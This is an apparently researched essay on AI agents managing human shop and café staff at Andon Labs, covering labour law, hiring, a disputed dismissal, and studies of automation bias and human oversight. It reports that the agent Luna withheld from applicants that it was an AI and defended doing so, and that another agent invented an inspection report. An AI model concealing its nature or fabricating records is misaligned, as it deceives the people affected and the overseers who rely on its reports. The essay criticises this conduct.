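Luna had a good reason to protect the stock, but California law generally entitles someone who works more than five hours to a 30-minute meal break, free of duties and with the right to leave the premises. Most shifts also include paid ten-minute rest breaks. A lone worker can agree in writing to a paid meal break on duty if the job allows no relief, and the state's labour office gives the example of a coffee kiosk with only one worker. The rest breaks must still be free of work. Luna's complaint was fair if the clerk had simply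 walked out on an errand, but if the clerk was going on a break, the order to stay could have cost Andon Labs an extra hour's pay.

Luna could not stand behind the counter for ten minutes while the clerk was away, as a human manager could. An AI manager needs either a second person on the rota or to let the clerk lock the door and put up a sign. Closing briefly costs almost nothing in a shop with so few customers.

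An operator can use cameras for theft prevention and safety without letting the agent use them to manage people. The agent could receive an alert that the shop is open and empty without seeing footage of the clerk. If footage seems to show a problem with someone's work, a person should look at it and ask the clerk what happened. California bans cameras in places such as toilets and changing rooms but largely leaves employers free to film the shop floor, so the limits there depend largely on the operator's own policy. In Sweden, data protection law requires employers to have a proper reason for filming staff, film no more than they need and tell staff about it.

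Andon Labs' researchers also read Luna's Slack messages with employees, Entrepreneur reports. This lets the researchers notice bad instructions, but it makes the employees research subjects too. Employees should know who reads their messages, how long the company keeps them and whether it might publish them.

### What the Stockholm inspection can show

Petersson says in Fortune that the café in Stockholm passed a labour inspection, which he counts among the experiment's most striking moments. The Swedish authorities do not seem to have published any findings, so this is the operator's own account.

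Inspectors from Sweden's Work Environment Authority normally walk around the workplace and ask who is responsible for safety, how the employer assesses risks to staff and what it does about them. They can also talk to employees and their safety representative. The rules cover workload and stress as well, so inspectors could reasonably ask about an AI manager that messages staff at midnight. If they find faults, they usually tell the employer what to fix and by when.

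Such an inspection is useful because the inspectors don't work for Andon Labs and can impose requirements. Passing it is good evidence that the café met the standards they checked that day. It reveals little about pay, because Sweden has no legal minimum wage and the authority does not enforce the collective agreements through which unions and employers set most wage floors. It also cannot show how Mona will treat the baristas after the next change of model.

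If Mona produced the paperwork, the café's pass shows that Mona can prepare documents for officials, which is useful but different from managing people well. One of Andon Labs' vending agents once invented an entire safety inspection report, so the pass would be stronger evidence if inspectors had compared the documents with the kitchen and spoken to the baristas in private.

### Painters, builders and gig workers

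The pledge of guaranteed pay probably does not cover the painters and builders Luna hired for the shop. Luna found the painters on Yelp and left a review after paying them, according to bzh.life. A painter who relies on Yelp for customers can lose work over one bad review, so an AI's judgement could affect someone's livelihood without a person checking it. A person should read any negative review before the agent posts it.

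Contractors in the United States have much weaker protection than employees. *Reimagining Workers' Rights in the Gig Economy*, an article on the New York State Bar Association's website, explains that most gig workers count as independent contractors and so fall outside the laws on wages and hours, discrimination and collective bargaining. It proposes a three-tier federal system that would give platform workers core protections and let them keep their flexibility. Carnegie Mellon University cites an Economic Policy Institute study which found that about one in seven gig workers earned less than the federal minimum wage in spring 2020, and notes that this was not necessarily illegal. That figure is old and comes from early in the pandemic.

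An agent cannot make someone a contractor just by calling them one. In California, a worker is generally an employee unless the hiring business can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. A painter with her own firm and other customers will usually meet this test when she paints a gift shop. Someone the agent books to restock the shelves every Tuesday probably won't, because restocking is part of the shop's usual business.

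An agent can easily miss licensing requirements. California requires a contractor's licence for most building and painting jobs above a small value, and if the painter has no licence, the law can treat the painter as the customer's employee. An agent that picks the cheapest painter on Yelp could therefore leave its operator responsible for an injured worker. Checking the licence number on the state's website takes a minute.

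Some AI agents can now find and pay people for errands and other physical tasks through dedicated sites such as RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. An agent that hires this way may never deal with the same person twice. If a payment fails, the worker has no shop to visit and may not know which company to claim against. European Union member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive presumes that a platform employs people if the facts show that it directs and controls them, though whether a marketplace for agents does so will depend on how it works.

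Andon Labs has itself used an AI agent to hire a gig worker. The worker was satisfied with the clear communication and fast payment, according to Progkids, a children's coding school that summarised the test on its website. The source is weak and covers only one job, and a worker who is paid quickly has little reason to complain. The test also raised the question of which rate an agent should offer if the legal minimum is $12 an hour, the market average is $15 and a living wage is $18.

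The operator should decide whether to pay $12 an hour or the living wage of $18 before the agent starts hiring, because an agent instructed to make a profit has an obvious reason to pay $12. On a two-hour job, the living wage adds $12 in total, which is a small expense for avoiding the accusation that a machine searched for the person who would accept the least. It adds more on longer jobs, but if the business can't afford it, the operator need not commission the work.

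Gig workers also need protection from the agent's other mistakes. The agent should give them the price, the task and the operator's legal name in writing, with a phone number that reaches a person. When the agent books a job, the software should set aside the full price where the agent cannot spend it, so that the worker still gets paid if someone freezes the agent's card partway through the job.

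### What staff, unions and Andon Labs think

Andon Labs' founders are more cautious about AI managers than their company's slogans suggest. Backlund said they want people to form an opinion on whether a future in which AI hires and manages humans is "something we even want", Moneywise reports. According to Entrepreneur, Petersson told The New York Times that the experiment proves businesses should not give AI full control, and he found it promising that the agents care about employees' well-being. But he doesn't expect that to last. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless, which may lead to a future people don't want to live in, Mint reports. That is a strong reason to set hours, breaks and pay in contracts and software now, while AI managers still treat staff leniently.

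The California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, a state bill that would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems affecting their jobs and limited what those systems could decide alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it was too broad. His objection has some merit for simple scheduling programs, which many shops use harmlessly, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that sets the rota, monitors the camera and answers requests for leave.

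The clerks disagree about Luna, their AI boss. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, called Luna probably the most lenient boss she has ever had. She also said that she has to "boss the boss" because it forgets things, and that an AI boss without humans wouldn't work. A clerk who has to keep track of the manager's work as well as her own is partly a manager, and her employer should pay her for that extra work.

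Felix Carson, another employee, told TIME that being managed by an AI is "nauseating", but that he is there because he needs work. Someone who needs the wages can't easily quit, even if he took the job voluntarily and is free to leave. An unhappy clerk may also be slow to report a problem if he thinks he could lose shifts for it.

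## Hiring, disciplining and dismissing staff

An AI manager's judgement matters most to staff when it hires or dismisses them. These decisions are harder to undo than a bad order of candles, which an operator can send back for the price of postage. Someone who has turned down another job for this one, or lost this one, can't easily get that job back. Luna has made both kinds of decision at Andon Market, and each time people had to supply something it had missed.

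### How Luna chooses staff

Luna offered some of its first applicants a job after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, The Next Web reports. Shops often hire after short interviews, so how Luna used the answers matters more than the length of the call. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience. Any shopkeeper might have done the same.

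Luna's search for a replacement after the August dismissal went worse. TechFeed, a Japanese digest of an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna recommended a candidate despite several warning signs, and interpreted frequent job changes as broad experience. Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees, but it gave them a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them. The candidate missed out only because Andon Labs made the job conditional on at least one confirmed reference.

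The operator should set such conditions before the agent advertises a job. The agent can collect applications and arrange interviews, but its software should not send an offer until a named person has recorded a reference and spoken to the candidate. This adds little work in the United States, where someone must already examine each new employee's proof of identity and right to work.

A person should also read a sample of the rejections. People will soon notice a bad hire, but nobody at the operator meets a good applicant whom the agent turned away. Rejections can also be unlawful. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, discusses Mobley v. Workday, in which a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, and a court has let the case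 go ahead as a nationwide collective action. His claim rests on disparate impact, the doctrine that a selection method can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect.

An agent should ask every applicant the same questions and keep the answers, because a discrimination claim is hard to answer when each applicant was asked something different. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. California also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential phone call, so an agent that records phone interviews has to ask first.

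### Telling applicants that the manager is an AI

According to The Next Web, Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked directly. It also defended not mentioning in the job advertisement that an AI ran the business, which was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing". It said this would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

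Luna may be right that some people would not apply if they knew, but that is the best reason to tell them. At least one of the shop's clerks finds the arrangement "nauseating", and someone who doesn't want an AI boss should find out before spending an afternoon on an interview or turning down another offer. Who gives the orders is a basic fact about a job, so an advertisement should include it, even though nobody expects one to list every drawback.

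The legal duty to disclose depends on where the shop is. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of AI systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Andon Labs built Mona on Google's model, so Andon Labs is probably the supplier, and Mona would now have to tell applicants in Stockholm that it is an AI. California's bot law only forbids deceiving people online to sell them something or influence their vote, so it doesn't cover a job interview by phone. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

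An operator can avoid the question of which law applies by putting two sentences in every advertisement: "An AI agent manages this shop from day to day and may interview you by phone. A person makes the final decision, and you can ask to speak to them at any stage." The agent should repeat this at the start of the call, because people skim advertisements.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Mint reports that Luna wrote the shop's handbook after someone asked whether it had basic workplace rules. Under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning. Further lateness could then lead to fewer hours or dismissal.

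One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one Sunday they were working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day they told Luna they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and they clocked in at 11:08. Luna had lost track of its policy and gave no warnings. According to TechFeed, Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

Andon Labs published parts of the logs in August 2026. Press reports of them give this sequence:

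1. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. TechFeed says that the request also mentioned grounds for dismissal.
2. Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning, because there was "no prior formal step on file". It added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting".
3. The person replied that the employee had already had several formal conversations, and asked Luna to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", in the wording that The Star quotes.
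4. Luna went through the record again and recommended dismissal. Besides the lateness, it cited breaches of financial rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised that the news should come in a conversation, Pirate Wires reports, which in practice meant from a person.

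TechFeed is the only source here for the six recorded arrivals, the mention of dismissal in the opening request and the alternative plan. It gets the date of the shop's opening wrong by a year, so these details need some caution.

Luna's model had changed since the shop opened, so an earlier version of Luna may have written the policy and perhaps excused some of the lateness that Claude Opus 4.8 later counted against the employee.

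### Whether the employee had warnings

Sources disagree about whether Luna gave any warnings before Andon Labs stepped in. The Next Web says Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, also reports repeated warnings. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, says Luna let every late arrival pass without a warning.

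The logs support Goryachev's version. Luna's note that there was no formal step on file isn't conclusive, because Luna had also forgotten its handbook. But the person from Andon Labs who corrected Luna did not point to any warnings that Luna had given. According to the Russian magazine *Profile*, that person said the formal conversations had taken place offline. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports that a member of staff told Luna about earlier warnings. Most likely, people at the company had warned the employee and nobody had told Luna.

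TechFeed says that these conversations included a written warning. If so, Andon Labs followed the handbook's steps reasonably well. But the published accounts include no copy or date of the warning, so the claim rests on the company's word. The employee, whose name is not public, has not given their side and did not respond to a request for comment. *Profile* reports that Felix Carson, one of the clerks, agreed that a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee sooner. Another colleague told Pirate Wires that the employee was unreliable.

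### Who made the decision

Andon Labs wrote that Luna "decided to part ways with an employee over repeated lateness", in an announcement reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. TIME's headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), also attributes the decision to the AI. There is a case for attributing it this way. Luna wrote the rule, assembled the grounds and recommended dismissal, and the people who reviewed its recommendation could have refused. Andon Labs also says that most other models would have done the same in replays of the case.

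The logs can also be read the opposite way, as showing that people steered Luna and it agreed. Luna had excused the employee for months and would probably have gone on doing so. When a person made it look at the policy, it chose a warning. It moved to dismissal only after the same person supplied new facts that it could not check and asked it to reconsider the employee's future. Petersson conceded that this request was a "leading question", according to *Profile*. Luna had in effect invited it by offering to go further than a warning if its superiors saw cause.

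A later log entry also suggests that people had the final say. When the employee left the shop empty one afternoon, Luna reported to the Board that this supported "the separation already greenlit". Somebody had therefore approved the dismissal while the employee was still working shifts, and Luna was now collecting evidence to support it.

The second account fits better. Luna would not have recommended dismissal without people's prompts, and the dismissal needed their approval. If TechFeed is right about the alternative plan, people also chose the harsher of two options. Luna acted more like an assistant who drafts the case for a manager, though Luna had also been the employee's boss.

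Andon Labs promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, and people did make this decision. But if people steer an agent towards a dismissal and then describe it as the agent's decision, nobody has to answer for it. An employee who asks why they lost their job gets Luna's list of reasons. If they ask why Luna dropped its proposal of a warning, the answer is that someone at the company told it about conversations it had not seen. That person can say they only asked a question, and the reviewers can say they only approved a recommendation.

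The review is also weaker when reviewers know that a colleague has prompted the agent towards dismissal, because they are mostly checking that it followed the prompt. The Next Web reports that Petersson said Andon Labs would overrule Luna if a decision was illegal or unethical, but he saw neither problem here. A reviewer who applies only that test will let through a lawful but mistaken decision, such as dismissing someone when a final warning would have been enough.

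Human managers also steer each other. An area manager may hint at the decision they want by asking a shop manager whether someone is "really the right fit". The shop manager can refuse, resign or later testify about the pressure, which Luna can't do in any useful sense. But Luna's conversation with the company is in writing, while most hints between managers go unrecorded. Andon Labs deserves credit for publishing enough of the conversation to let outsiders challenge the headline.

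Labour law scholar De Stefano (2025) argues that AI systems increasingly build managers' powers into automated processes that are hard to scrutinise or contest. The log could have made this dismissal easier to contest than most, but only if the employee had seen it in time.

### European law on decisions by machines alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Dismissal clearly has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer who relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

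Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could try to avoid it by having a manager click "approve" after each of the agent's decisions. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made a similar workaround harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan by a lender. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

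By analogy, an agent's recommendation to dismiss someone could count as the decision if the employer relies on it heavily. The analogy is imperfect because the court was worried that neither of two companies would be responsible, whereas a café that employs its own staff is responsible for both the recommendation and the dismissal. Even so, an operator in Stockholm would be unwise to assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because a person signs off on the dismissal.

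In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether such a signature showed meaningful human review. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and argued that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had failed to show what the reviewers knew, what qualified them or what their review had added, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

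In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court also treated fraud scores and the earnings profiles that affected which rides drivers got as automated decisions, and ordered Ola to explain them. An agent that controls the rota has similar power. If it cuts a barista's hours from 35 a week to six, the barista will probably leave without being dismissed.

Andon Labs would have had a better answer than Uber if the dismissal had happened in Stockholm, because its people knew the employee, had apparently spoken to them several times, and plainly had the power to choose another outcome. But evidence that people made the decision also weakens the claim that an AI fired someone, and the company would have to defend the decision as its own.

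Three other sets of European rules matter for the café:

- The Platform Work Directive, which member states have until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, requires a human being to take any decision to end or suspend a platform worker's contract or account. The worker must get written reasons, can ask for a review and must have an answer within two weeks. A café with its own baristas is probably not a platform, but these rules are a good model for one.
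- The AI Act treats systems that select, evaluate or dismiss staff as high-risk. Employers who use them must tell the workers affected, keep logs for at least six months and give oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.
- Swedish employment law requires objective reasons for dismissing a permanent employee, and normally two weeks' warning that the employer is considering it. The employee and their union can ask for talks before the employer decides. These protections are much weaker during a trial period, which can last six months.

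### California's rules

In California, by contrast, most employers can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, so a dismissal for being late 17 times raises few legal problems by itself. But they may not dismiss anyone for an unlawful reason, such as a disability, a complaint about wages or taking protected sick leave. If some of the 17 late arrivals had followed medical appointments, Luna's count would have included absences that the law might protect, and the handbook search would not have revealed this.

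A handbook can also limit the employer, because California's courts sometimes treat a promise of warnings before dismissal as part of the employment contract. Luna's policy stated only what "could" happen, which probably leaves the employer free to skip a step. Even so, before an agent publishes disciplinary rules, the operator should have a person check them for this risk.

According to Fortune (2025), the vetoed No Robo Bosses bill would have required human oversight of promotions, demotions, discipline and dismissals. A newer California law, dated 30 September 2026, addresses dismissals decided by AI alone. It came too late to cover the dismissal at Andon Market, but operators in the state need to check its scope and start date before they dismiss anyone.

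From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will add duties for larger businesses that use technology to make significant decisions about people, including hiring and dismissal, without real human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, considers other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Andon Labs is probably too small to be covered, because the regulations mainly apply to businesses with revenue above about $26 million or a large trade in personal data. But any operator can use this definition of human involvement, which is clearer than the word "solely".

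Goryachev points out that employers in the United States remain legally responsible for their decisions, regardless of what produced the recommendation. An operator can't defend a discriminatory dismissal by blaming its AI agent.

### A procedure for dismissing someone

The agent may report a concern about a member of staff, but it should have no tool for issuing a formal warning, cutting someone's hours as a punishment or ending their employment. People should handle all three, using the same steps for each. The deadlines below suit a small business, but any longer ones in local law would replace them.

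1. **Collect the evidence without the agent.** Someone at the operator takes clock-in times, rotas, receipts and messages from the original systems. They also save everything that people wrote to the agent about the employee, because a leading question is part of the evidence.
2. **Give notice.** The employee gets a letter with the specific complaints, the dates, copies of the evidence and the possible outcomes. They have at least five working days to prepare, on full pay, and can bring a colleague or union representative to the meeting.
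3. **Hear the reply.** A person meets the employee and asks what happened. The employee can also answer in writing, and neither the meeting nor the letter goes through the agent.
4. **Have a named person decide.** This person has not prompted the agent about the case. They read the evidence and the employee's reply before any recommendation from the agent, since experiments show that reviewers tend to defer to a machine's advice. They then write down which complaints they accept, why a lighter penalty would not do, and what part the agent played. They sign it.
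5. **Allow an appeal to someone else.** The employee has ten working days to appeal to a person who took no part in the decision and can give the job back with lost pay. The operator does not fill the job permanently until the appeal is over.

If someone has stolen money or threatened a colleague, the operator can send them home at once on full pay and then follow the same steps.

A company of eight or ten may have difficulty finding two people who have not been involved, so Andon Labs could pay an outside employment adviser to hear appeals. If the decider needs four hours and the adviser two, their time costs $600 at an assumed $100 an hour. Two weeks of full-time wages at $24 an hour add $1,920 while the procedure runs, though the shop still gets the employee's work unless it has sent them home.

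One objection is that this procedure makes it harder to dismiss people who deserve it, and that colleagues have to cover for them in the meantime. It does take about two weeks longer than dismissing someone by phone. But the lateness at Andon Market went on for months because nobody acted on it, and two weeks would have been a small part of that delay. Those weeks would also have given the employee their first chance to answer the case against them with the evidence in front of them.

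### The lateness case under this procedure

The employee was late for three in every four shifts, so they probably reached the limit of three late arrivals after about four shifts. If the clock-in system had sent an alert then, a person would have spoken with the employee, who would have had about 19 shifts to improve. Most of the unfairness in the case comes from the months when nobody enforced the rule.

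Since that did not happen, the person collecting evidence in August would have had to check each complaint separately.

| Complaint | Evidence from outside the agent | What to ask the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 17 late arrivals | Clock-in times, rota, alarm log | Was there a reason, such as illness or caring for someone? Had Luna agreed to a later start? |
| Lateness after a warning | A dated letter, and a statement from whoever gave it | Did you receive it, and what did you understand it to mean? |
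| Personal snacks on the company card | Receipts and card statement | Had anyone allowed this? |
| Ignored instructions | The original messages | Did they arrive during a shift, and did they contradict each other? |
| Leaving the shop empty | Messages and the camera image | Was this a break? |

Clock-in data would have strengthened the case against the employee. Luna's records showed six late arrivals in 23 shifts, about one in four, but the employee was actually late for about three in four. Independent evidence can also protect the employer when an agent is too lenient.

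The employee's best defence is that Luna had excused the lateness. The policy covered "unexcused" lateness, and a manager who replies "no problem at all" has arguably excused it. This defence is stronger for the 10:45 arrival than for the extra 23 minutes the employee took without asking. An employer who has tolerated lateness for months should normally announce a date from which it will enforce the rule, and count only lateness after that date.

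The decider should also compare the case with how the business treated other staff. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona together let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. If those include this employee's 17, other people account for ten, and the employee could fairly ask whether any of them faced dismissal. Being late 17 times is a good reason for treating this employee differently, but someone has to give the employee that reason.

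The complaint about leaving the shop should be dropped from the reasons altogether, because it arose after somebody had approved the dismissal.

The decision then depends mainly on whether Andon Labs can produce a written warning. If it can, and the employee kept arriving late after receiving it, a named person could reasonably sign the dismissal. If it has only someone's memory of a few conversations, the employee should get the final written warning and two-week plan that Luna reportedly suggested.

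## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

Andon Labs promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. A person's signature isn't enough to keep that promise. Suppose an AI agent proposes to halve a clerk's hours and a reviewer signs. If the reviewer would have signed a proposal to keep the hours unchanged just as readily, the clerk's income depended on the agent's judgement alone.

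To check whether human review has become a formality, an operator can plant known mistakes in the agent's recommendations and measure how often the reviewer objects to them. The reviewer's overall rate of agreement is not enough to tell, because someone who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may be careless or may be working with a very good agent.

### What a reviewer needs

To review a decision meaningfully, a person needs evidence, time, competence and the power to reach a different decision. The paperwork can look fine even if any of these is missing.

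- A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary lacks evidence. Luna reportedly recorded six of one employee's 17 late arrivals, so anyone relying on its records would have been wrong about the central fact of the case.
- A reviewer who fits cases in between other jobs lacks time. Reading a summary takes one minute, while opening the rota, the clock-in data and the messages takes twenty.
- A software engineer may lack competence in running a shop. They could approve a "minor" rota change without noticing that it gives a clerk a late closing shift followed by an early opening one.
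- A reviewer lacks power if they may overrule the agent only when a decision is illegal or unethical, the test that Petersson described for Luna.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a similar list but add that overseers need the right intentions. This is a problem at Andon Labs, which advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" on its Y Combinator profile, so an employee who often overrules Luna makes the product look worse. A reviewer from outside the company would not have that conflict of interest.

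### Experiments on people who review AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. The EU's AI Act names it and requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can stay aware of it. But knowing about the bias doesn't remove it, and several experiments have measured how strong it can be.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 jobs, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The résumés came from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how strongly the AI favoured one race. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a biased AI, they followed its bias, choosing the favoured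 candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Some did so even though they rated the AI's advice as poor or unimportant. HR Dive reports that Kyra Wilson, the lead researcher, said people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious.

The simulated bias was plausible. *BiasLab* (2026) cites earlier work by Wilson in which language models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of cases. In the same work, reducing résumés to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. That should worry anyone hiring for a shop, since many applicants for a first job have little to put on a résumé.

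Despite TechRepublic's headline, the 528 participants were members of the public recruited online, and they had no stake in whom they hired. The candidates were also equally good, so accepting the AI's choice saved effort without lowering the quality of the hire. People would probably resist more if the AI recommended someone plainly worse. The 90 per cent figure is best read as a measure of how much an AI can sway close decisions, and hiring a shop assistant is often a close decision.

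Professionals behaved differently in a larger European study. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The researchers had either programmed the AI to be fair or left it biased. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it.

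An earlier account from the EU Policy Lab (2024) stresses instead that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Both accounts can be true. A reviewer who follows one recommendation in five, regardless of which AI made it, mostly ignores the advice and also fails to tell good advice from bad. Such a reviewer is no better at catching the AI's mistakes than one who approves everything, and replaces the AI's bias with their own.

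Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they thought was an AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

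*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a further difficulty with staff decisions. A scan has a correct classification, but nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been in hiring, so it is very hard to show afterwards that the AI unduly influenced a particular reviewer. An operator therefore has to get the procedure right beforehand.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer may start out competent and get worse through lack of practice. The best-known recent evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

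Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After they had got used to it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients when working without it. The 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the drop happened within months.

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. The researchers did not assign patients to the AI at random, so the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after introducing the AI, so doctors may have missed more growths because they were tired. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from under two percentage points to over ten. The finding also may not apply to staffing decisions, because spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from deciding whether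 a clerk deserves another chance.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were and working out what had failed. A manager who relies on an AI might likewise remember how to fill in a rota but get worse at noticing mistakes in it.

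The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure". The person's attention fades because they mostly do nothing, and then their skill fades too. The article's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. Its operators saw cryptic error messages so often that they learned to press a key and carry on, and the machine gave several patients massive overdoses.

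At an AI company that runs a shop, the reviewers may never have had the skill, since few programmers have sacked anyone. Training matters more for them than keeping in practice, and the outside employment adviser suggested earlier is worth the fee.

### Whether weak review is worse than none

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, has made the most influential argument against relying on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make things worse because the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt algorithms that nobody would otherwise accept. He also argues that the person overseeing the algorithm gets the blame when something goes wrong.

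New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires companies to disclose how their tools perform, but has exemptions if people are still involved, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*. An employer can therefore avoid scrutiny of its AI by adding a human reviewer, even though reviewers in Wilson's experiment followed a biased AI.

The same worry applies to Andon Labs' pledge, which makes it easier to accept an AI that hires people, even without evidence that the AI hires well.

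Green's remedy is to put the burden of proof on the organisation. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval. It isn't practical for a gift shop to hold a public consultation before hiring a clerk, but it can justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its oversight works.

Human review can do more than catch errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside freedom from discrimination. A clerk fired for lateness can ask a named person to explain the decision, and can tell that person the lateness began when a parent fell ill. A requirement for human review also gives courts something to enforce. Uber's drivers could challenge the closure of their accounts partly because the law required real human involvement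 and the company could not show there had been any.

Lyons reports in *Amazon VP argues human-in-the-loop AI governance is flawed because humans are inconsistent* that Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, thinks human reviewers are overrated because people are inconsistent and make mistakes, just as AI systems do. He is right about people's flaws, but a human reviewer can be useful without having better judgement than the AI system.

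The value of review depends mainly on the reviewer judging each case independently of the agent. Suppose each is wrong about one dismissal in ten, for unrelated reasons. In a hundred dismissals, they will both be wrong about only one and will disagree about 18, which someone can look at again. If the reviewer copies the agent, they will never disagree, and all ten of the agent's mistakes will go through.

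Green is right that a promise of oversight should never count as evidence that a system is safe. But dropping the review while the agent keeps making recommendations would leave staff worse off. For dismissals, the operator has a simpler option: stop asking the agent for a recommendation. A person needs to spend several hours with the original records and the employee anyway, so the agent's opinion saves little time, and it can bias how that person reads everything afterwards.

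### What improves a review

The best-supported safeguard is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the agent's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that made them decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding the AI's explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so operators can expect complaints.

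The method can also reduce accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This is acceptable in a dismissal, because a reviewer who wrongly sticks to "not yet" can revisit the case next month. The method makes less sense for routine decisions such as ordering milk.

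*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check. For a shop, this means showing the clock-in data on the same screen as the agent's claim that an employee was late. A longer or better-written explanation from the agent would not give the reviewer independent evidence for checking that claim.

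Gilman (2025), in *Your manager might be asking AI*, reports that bosses already turn to AI for major personnel decisions, so a busy reviewer may well paste Luna's recommendation into a chatbot. The chatbot may not be an independent check, because models trained in similar ways can share blind spots, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did. It may also defer to Luna. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a July 2026 study in which researchers cast language models as superiors and subordinates. The subordinates gave in to persuasion more readily and more often went along with unsafe requests from their superiors. A model asked to check "the store manager's decision" might therefore give way just because of the manager's title. An operator who wants a second model's view should send it the evidence without the manager's title or conclusion.

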